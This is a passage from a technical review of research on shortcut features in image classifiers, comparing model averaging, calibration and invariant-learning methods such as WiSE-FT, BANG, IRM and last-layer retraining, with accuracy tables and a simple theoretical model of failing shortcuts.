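| Label smoothing of 0.10 | 54.3 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Mixup | 56.8 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 56.6 | 64.9 | 58.2 |

With both techniques, BANG raises the averaged model's mean by 1.9 points, and accuracy on ImageNet barely changes (81.6 per cent against 81.7). Accuracy on ImageNet-A, where the fine-tuned model was so overconfident, improves by 6 points, which accounts for more than half of the gain in the mean. The amount of smoothing hardly matters. When it was combined with Mixup, four settings from 0.05 to 0.20 all gave the averaged model a mean of 64.8 or 64.9 per cent, so it makes little difference that the two means in the last row appear to come from different settings.

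#### Better calibration or a better member?

The fine-tuned model also improved, from 53.8 to 56.6 per cent, so the averaged model might have gained simply because one of its members was more accurate. Mixup produced most of that improvement, so the mixup results are hard to interpret.

Label smoothing gives a cleaner comparison. With smoothing of 0.05, the fine-tuned model was slightly less accurate than with ordinary fine-tuning, but the averaged model gained 0.6 points. With smoothing of 0.20, the fine-tuned model was no better than with ordinary fine-tuning, at 53.7 per cent, but the averaged model gained 0.4 points. Colour changes and smoothing of 0.10 produced almost equally accurate fine-tuned models, but the averaged model was half a point more accurate with smoothing. These comparisons suggest that lower confidence has a separate benefit, but the differences are small and Lin and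 colleagues give no error bars.

Lin and colleagues also counted the images that the zero-shot and averaged models classified correctly and the fine-tuned model got wrong. These made up 10.6 per cent of images with WiSE-FT and 13.4 per cent with BANG. This 2.8-point increase exceeds the overall gain of 1.9 points, so the averaged model's correct answers in all the other groups, including FalseFalseTrue cases, must have fallen by about 0.9 points. BANG's advantage therefore comes from images that the zero-shot model already classified correctly, as the theoretical example would suggest. Lin and colleagues don't report whether FalseFalseTrue cases became more or less common.

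### Rescaling without retraining

To isolate the effect of scale, Lin and colleagues also kept the ordinary fine-tuned model and changed only how they combined it with the zero-shot model. Reducing the fine-tuned model's share in the last layer alone left the mean at 63.0 per cent. Reducing it in every layer raised the mean to 64.1 per cent, an increase more than half as large as BANG's.

The paper's two-part model accounts for the difference. Shrinking the classifier doesn't shrink the features, so the confident member still dominates the features that the averaged network computes. Applying a temperature to the fine-tuned model's output has the same limitation, because it is equivalent to dividing the last layer by a constant.

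But the successful version is WiSE-FT with a different mixing coefficient α. If fine-tuning changed the zero-shot weights θ₀ by Δ, the mixed weights are θ₀ + αΔ, so a smaller α partly undoes fine-tuning. This reduces the fine-tuned model's influence, but it differs from shrinking that model's scores while leaving its predictions unchanged.

Lin and colleagues also chose α separately for each test set, taking the best of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Since 0.5 gives the ordinary average, this choice could not lower the result. Choosing α this way requires labelled examples from each test set, which a user facing an unfamiliar distribution would not have. We can conclude from the 64.1 per cent result that the equal mix was not the best one for every set, but not how much of BANG's improvement comes from calibration.

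### Calibrating before averaging outputs

With output averaging, the remedy is simpler because a temperature can rescale each member's scores without changing its predictions. Kumar and colleagues combine a standard model, which tends to rely on shortcuts, with a robust model trained or adapted to rely on them less. They set each model's temperature so that its average confidence matches its accuracy on held-out in-distribution data, then average the two models' probabilities.

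Their theoretical argument for adding logits assumes that both models are calibrated, that the classes are equally common, and that within each class one model's output gives no information about the other's. Under these assumptions, by Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given both outputs is proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities for it. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding logits, so the plain sum is the best way to combine the outputs. If one model's logits are multiplied by a very large number, the sum gives the same predictions as that model alone. The animal models violate the independence assumption because they both use shape.

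Kumar and colleagues tested the method on fourteen datasets, three of them with artificial shifts that reverse a shortcut's usual relation to the label.

| Predictor | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 64.3% |
| Robust model | 74.6% |
| Ensemble with weights tuned on in-distribution data | 72.1% |
| Uncalibrated ensemble | 73.1% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 74.7% |

Without calibration, averaging gave a worse result than the robust model alone. Tuning the members' weights for in-distribution accuracy lowered it further, probably because that favours the standard model, whose shortcuts work on such data. Calibration recovered the loss, but the ensemble was then barely better than the robust model. But on the eleven natural shifts, the calibrated ensemble scored 74.5 per cent, compared with 72.3 for the robust model and 65.2 for the standard one.

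Kumar and colleagues point out that earlier studies found no benefit from calibrating members that differ mostly in their random seeds or data augmentation. Members trained the same way are likely to be similarly overconfident, in which case their scores are already balanced.

#### Why calibration may not carry over

A temperature fitted on in-distribution data reflects how reliable a model is while its shortcuts work. If grass always accompanies cows in the held-out photographs, high confidence based on grass is justified there, but the model remains just as confident when a photograph shows a dog on grass.

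In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after calibration was 1.6 percentage points in distribution for the standard model and 2.3 for the robust model. Out of distribution, the gaps were 11.3 and 6.8 points. In some cases the standard model was more confident than the robust one but less accurate. Lin and colleagues found the same problem when they calibrated the fine-tuned CLIP model on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, its confidence was still above 60 per cent, but its accuracy was below 40 per cent.

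The calibrated ensembles could still do well on natural shifts because averaging depends on the members' relative confidence. If a shift weakens both models' evidence by the same factor, both become equally overconfident, and the unweighted sum of their logits still ranks the classes correctly. If the standard model's shortcut is missing from the image, that model may score the classes almost equally, so the robust model's scores determine the prediction. Kumar and colleagues prove that under either condition, or a mixture of the two, the ensemble is at least as accurate as each member.

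FalseFalseTrue cases involve shortcuts that support wrong classes. The closest condition in Kumar and colleagues' theory is a reversed shortcut. They prove that the ensemble's accuracy under this condition lies between those of its members, and results on the three artificial datasets followed this pattern. In one, Waterbirds, land birds appear against water and water birds against land. But the theory assumes that only one member follows the misleading shortcut, so it doesn't cover two members whose shortcuts support different wrong classes.

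### Newer methods for calibrated fine-tuning

Some fine-tuning methods aim to keep a model's confidence calibrated under distribution shift. In *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023) prove that out-of-distribution classification error and calibration error share an upper bound that depends on in-distribution calibration error and on how much the inputs vary in their least variable direction. Their method encourages more variation in that direction and trains the model to imitate a moving average of its earlier versions. Because the result is an upper bound, good in-distribution calibration alone doesn't guarantee good calibration elsewhere.

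*Prompt tuning* adapts CLIP by learning a replacement for part of the caption's wording instead of retraining the whole model. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a calibration method to models adapted this way and reports consistent improvements on four shifted test sets (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A).

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, adjust the model's confidence for each image without further training. They measure how far the fine-tuned model's logits have moved from the original CLIP model's and use that difference to set the image's scaling factor. The method improved calibration across 11 datasets and five fine-tuning methods, including on unfamiliar classes and under distribution shift.

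The scaling factor is always positive, so it doesn't change the fine-tuned model's own predictions. But if an ensemble averaged the rescaled logits with the original model's logits, the factor would change the fine-tuned model's influence from image to image, which a single temperature cannot do. Lv and colleagues evaluate the calibration of single fine-tuned models, so it is still untested whether this would let an ensemble correct more images that both members get wrong.

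## Is relying on many shortcuts safer than removing them?

Calibration balances how much each member's shortcuts count but leaves them in place. Research on invariant learning tries to remove them, whereas Lin and colleagues favour using many different ones.

The two approaches also measure success differently. Theorists of invariant learning usually judge a model by the environment where it performs worst. An environment is a setting in which the shortcuts have a particular relation to the labels, such as a beach where every cow stands on sand. Lin and colleagues judge a model by its average accuracy over environments in which shortcuts stop matching the labels at random.

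### How can training tell a shortcut from an invariant feature?

The best-known method is Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. It needs training data from several environments and treats a model as two parts: a representation Φ, which extracts features from the image, and a classifier w, which turns those features into scores. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) defines the combination as invariant if the same w achieves the lowest possible error on those features in every environment. IRM looks for the invariant combination with the lowest total training error.

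Suppose the photographs come from two farms. On the first, 95 per cent of the cows stand on grass, and on the second, 70 per cent do. Grass deserves more weight on the first farm than on the second, so no classifier that uses it can be the best one on both. An animal's shape has the same relation to the label on both farms. To meet the condition, Φ must discard the grass and keep the shape.

This works only if the environments differ. In the animal example, background and fur predict the label in the training photographs as well as shape does. Splitting those photographs into groups would not help, because all three would look invariant. Removing a shortcut therefore requires information that ordinary training doesn't use, such as varied environments, labels for the shortcut, or a few images in which the shortcut fails.

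*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) summarises the method's main guarantee: if both parts of the model are linear and the training environments are diverse enough, a predictor that is invariant across them stays invariant in every other environment. Such a predictor would recognise cows on sand, snow or concrete without having trained on those backgrounds.

### Why has removal been difficult?

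Modern networks are not linear, and few datasets come from many clearly different environments. Lin and colleagues cite *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) for two of the main objections to IRM, that it needs a very large number of environments and that it has no guarantee for non-linear models. They add that large networks and difficult optimisation cause further problems. A network that fits all its training images perfectly has almost no error in any environment, so requiring w to be the best classifier in every environment no longer rules out the shortcuts.

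The practical version of IRM also simplifies the original condition. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that this version can miss natural invariances even in simple problems, can do worse than ordinary training, and is very sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

Large comparisons have been discouraging too. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a test platform with seven datasets and nine algorithms. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the best methods on all seven. The two researchers, who had also worked on the original IRM paper, argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Leng (2026) reports that ordinary training still beats most such methods on standard benchmarks.

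Lin and colleagues contrast this record with that of ensembles, which are easy to build and have often improved out-of-distribution accuracy. That is a good reason to use ensembles, given the available methods, but it doesn't show that a model is better with shortcuts than without them.

### Average or worst case?

An ensemble may be no better than its members when each is judged by its worst environment. In Lin and colleagues' simplest example, a member's three shortcuts outweigh its two invariant features if all three point to the same wrong class. The average of two such members has four invariant features and six shortcuts, and the shortcuts again outweigh the invariant features if all six point to the same wrong class. The member and the ensemble therefore each have an environment in which they misclassify every image of some class.

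Averaging reduces how often an environment makes a wrong class outscore the true one. At p = 0.9, this happens in 5.4 per cent of cases for a single member and 1.0 per cent for the average. Both models get the same score under a worst-case theory, so Lin and colleagues consider such a theory too pessimistic to explain why ensembles succeed.

The right measure depends on how people will use the model. An app that identifies animals for users all over the world is used in many environments, so average accuracy describes its performance fairly well. A wildlife camera fixed on one beach has the same background in every photograph. In the theoretical model, a broken shortcut affects all the images of a class at once. An average accuracy of 97.3 per cent can therefore mean that the ensemble is almost perfect in most environments but gets a whole class wrong in a few, and the high average does not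 help someone whose camera is in one of those few.

### Do extra shortcuts help in the theoretical model?

In Lin and colleagues' theory, the best model uses no shortcuts, even when models are judged by average accuracy. The theory assumes that invariant features always point to the true class, so a model that uses only those features makes a negligible number of errors, all due to noise. The remaining question is what happens when a model that already uses some shortcuts gains more.

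Let a model use n_v invariant features and n_s shortcuts, each adding one point to the class it indicates. Against any one wrong class, the invariant features contribute a margin of n_v. A shortcut indicates the true class with probability 1 − 2p/3 and that wrong class with probability p/3, so it contributes 1 − p on average. The random variation in the margin grows with the square root of n_s. Accuracy therefore increases with the ratio

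(n_v + (1 − p)n_s) / √n_s.

If n_v is fixed, this ratio falls as n_s increases to n_v/(1 − p), then rises. At this minimum, the shortcuts contribute as much to the expected margin as the invariant features do. For n_v = 5 and p = 0.9, the minimum is at 50 shortcuts. The table gives approximate accuracies for p = 0.9.

| Invariant features | Shortcuts | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | – | 100% |
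| 5 | 20 | 1.57 | 94% |
| 5 | 40 | 1.42 | 92% |
| 5 | 50 | 1.41 | 92% |
| 5 | 125 | 1.57 | 94% |
| 10 | 40 | 2.21 | 99% |

A model with 20 shortcuts at first gets worse as it gains more, and it needs more than 125 to do better than it did with 20. The turning point comes earlier if shortcuts break less often (at 10 shortcuts when p = 0.5), and a model with no invariant features benefits from every extra shortcut. The networks trained on colour patches may have been close to that last case, if they ignored the digit.

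The last row describes the average of two members, each with 5 invariant features and 20 shortcuts of its own. This average has as many shortcuts as the model in the third row but twice the invariant signal, which accounts for the improvement. The signal doubles even if both members use the same five invariant features, because each feature then counts twice in the sum of their scores, as shape does in the animal example. "Diversifying shortcuts" therefore describes only part of what helps, because the invariant signal must also grow with the number of members.

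A partner with 20 shortcuts and no invariant features makes the ensemble worse than the original member, because combining the two amounts to adding 20 shortcuts to one model. Lin and colleagues note this exception. By the same formula, giving the partner a single invariant feature turns the loss into a very small gain (a ratio of 1.58 instead of 1.57).

#### When nobody knows which feature to remove

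The theory makes removal look easy because it labels every feature in advance. The advantage of averaging is that it needs no such labels. In *Objective-Driven Ensembles*, Christidis, Van Aelst and Zamar analyse a similar choice in numerical prediction. One variable truly determines the outcome with strength β, and a second, irrelevant variable matches it almost exactly in a small training sample. A method that picks one variable picks the wrong one about half the time, so its expected squared error on new data rises by β². Averaging a model of each variable adds only β²/2. Using the right variable alone would add no error, but it is almost impossible to tell from the training sample which one that is.

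Lin and colleagues' theory also leaves out a reason to keep shortcuts, because it assumes that invariant features are always visible and correct. In a real photograph, a bush may hide most of a dog, and then the floor and the black fur may be the best evidence left. A model that had discarded those shortcuts would have little evidence to use.

### What if the shortcuts fail together?

The benefit of averaging in this theory depends on shortcuts failing independently, but real shortcuts often share a cause. When a cow is photographed on a beach instead of in a pasture, the colour and texture of the ground and the surrounding plants all change together. Two members might rely on different cues from this set and still fail on the same photographs.

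A small change to the theory shows how much shared failures matter. Suppose that with probability c, all the shortcuts point to the same wrong class, and that otherwise they break independently as before. In the simplest example, whenever all the shortcuts fail together, every member is wrong and so is their average. At p = 0.9 and c = 0.1, a member's error rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.135, or about 22 per cent, and the average's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027, or about 12 per cent.

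| Model | Error if shortcuts break independently | Error if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 13.5% | 22% |
| Average of two members | 2.7% | 12% |
| Average of a very large number of members | close to 0% | 10% |
| Invariant features only | 0% | 0% |

If the shortcuts are independent, averaging two members cuts the error to a fifth. If they occasionally fail together, averaging two cuts it by slightly less than half, and adding more members of this kind can't bring it below c. This limit applies because each member's shortcuts outnumber its invariant features. If the invariant features carried more weight, they would determine the prediction even when every shortcut failed.

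SingleColorMNIST, where averaging had no effect, is the extreme case. Nobody has measured how often different shortcuts fail together in natural photographs. Without that measurement, average accuracy under random failure is not a reliable forecast.

### What do worst-group tests show?

Researchers who try to remove shortcuts usually test their methods on datasets with one known shortcut. They divide the test images into groups by class and shortcut, and report the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. This worst-group accuracy is a practical version of the worst-case standard.

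Waterbirds and CelebA are the dominant datasets in this work, and *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports their composition. In Waterbirds, 73 per cent of the training images show land birds on land, 22 per cent show water birds on water, and only 5 per cent break this pattern. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from non-blond celebrities. Blond men make up just 1 per cent of the images, so a network can use gender as a shortcut for hair colour.

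Ordinary training does worse as the shortcut becomes more dependable in the training data. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) varied the share of Waterbirds training images whose background matched the bird. As that share rose from 70 to 100 per cent, worst-group accuracy fell from 84 to 30 per cent, while the mean over the groups fell from 93 to 67. The choice of accuracy measure can also reverse how methods rank. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023), ordinary training had the best average accuracy of the methods compared and the lowest worst-group accuracy.

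#### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) propose one of the simplest remedies. They train a network in the ordinary way, freeze everything except its last layer, and retrain that layer on a small set of images in which all groups are equally common. The method relies on the finding that ordinary networks learn invariant features but give shortcuts too much weight in the last layer. Another remedy, Group DRO, trains the whole network to reduce the error on whichever group currently has the highest error.

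*Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2024) compares last-layer retraining with majority-vote ensembles whose members differ only in their random seeds. Besides the two image datasets, it uses CivilComments, a toxic comment detection task in which mentions of demographic groups act as a shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Predictor | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
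|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.1% | 32.3% | 75.5% |
| Majority vote | 59.3% | 37.2% | 76.1% |
| One network, last layer retrained | 86.7% | 88.9% | 76.5% |
| Majority vote of retrained networks | 90.0% | 90.3% | 76.6% |

On the two image datasets, voting added about 5 points, while retraining the last layer added 33 and 57. Even the 5-point gain is uncertain, because Kenfack and colleagues report the same Waterbirds ensemble figures alongside the result for a larger network, which scored 65.6 per cent alone. If the voting networks were that size, voting made the result worse.

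Removing shortcuts also lowered average accuracy. On CivilComments, retraining lowered it from 90.1 to 85.7 per cent and raised worst-group accuracy by one point. On CelebA, average accuracy fell by about 3 points, a small loss compared with the large gain in worst-group accuracy.

This is strong evidence that developers should correct a shortcut directly when it dominates and a balanced set of images is available. But it is a poor test of Lin and colleagues' idea, because the members all learn from the same dominant shortcut and are therefore likely to make similar mistakes. All three tasks also have only two classes, so neither voting nor output averaging can be right when every member is wrong. The comparison is also unequal because the ensembles received no information about the groups.

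A fairer test would need at least three classes and several shortcuts that can fail separately. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) describes two newer benchmarks that partly meet these requirements. UrbanCars contains several kinds of shortcut, and Spawrious includes versions with more complicated relations between classes and shortcuts than Waterbirds has.

### Collecting features first and removing shortcuts later

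The two approaches can also work in sequence. Leng's method, DOREEN, first trains several networks at once with a penalty for learning similar features, then joins their features into one set that can include both shortcuts and invariant features. It then trains a new classifier on this set with a method that favours invariant features, such as V-REx, which penalises differences in error between training environments.

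Leng tested both stages on three versions of ColoredMNIST. In the first version, colour predicts the label better than the digit does during training, but is misleading at test time. In the second version, the digit is the better predictor. The third version has an extremely strong colour shortcut.

| Dataset | Features | Ordinary classifier | Classifier trained with V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour more predictive | Ordinary | 12.4% | 66.0% |
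| Colour more predictive | Diverse | 17.7% | 69.6% |
| Digit more predictive | Ordinary | 73.8% | 81.2% |
| Digit more predictive | Diverse | 76.2% | 85.6% |
| Extreme colour shortcut | Ordinary | 10.0% | 49.0% |
| Extreme colour shortcut | Diverse | 18.6% | 56.7% |

When colour was the better predictor, diverse features alone added 5 points and V-REx alone added more than 50. An ordinary classifier kept following the colour even when it had better features available. Diversity still helped the second stage on all three datasets, most of all with the extreme shortcut. Combining the features of networks that differed only by chance was less useful. With V-REx, the combined features scored 65.4 per cent on the first dataset, no better than a single network's features.

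These datasets have one main shortcut, so they again favour removal. Leng also tested the method on FMoW, a set of satellite images showing many kinds of land use, and measured accuracy in the worst-performing part of the data. With ordinary features, last-layer retraining reached 42.0 per cent, compared with 33.0 for Group DRO and 33.1 for V-REx. With diverse features, last-layer retraining reached 45.1 per cent and the other two gained between 1 and 2 points. Last-layer retraining had the advantage of extra labelled images in which the shortcut no longer held. A developer with such images can therefore use diversity to find more invariant features and then reduce the weight of the shortcuts, while one without them has to rely on the shortcuts failing in different ways.
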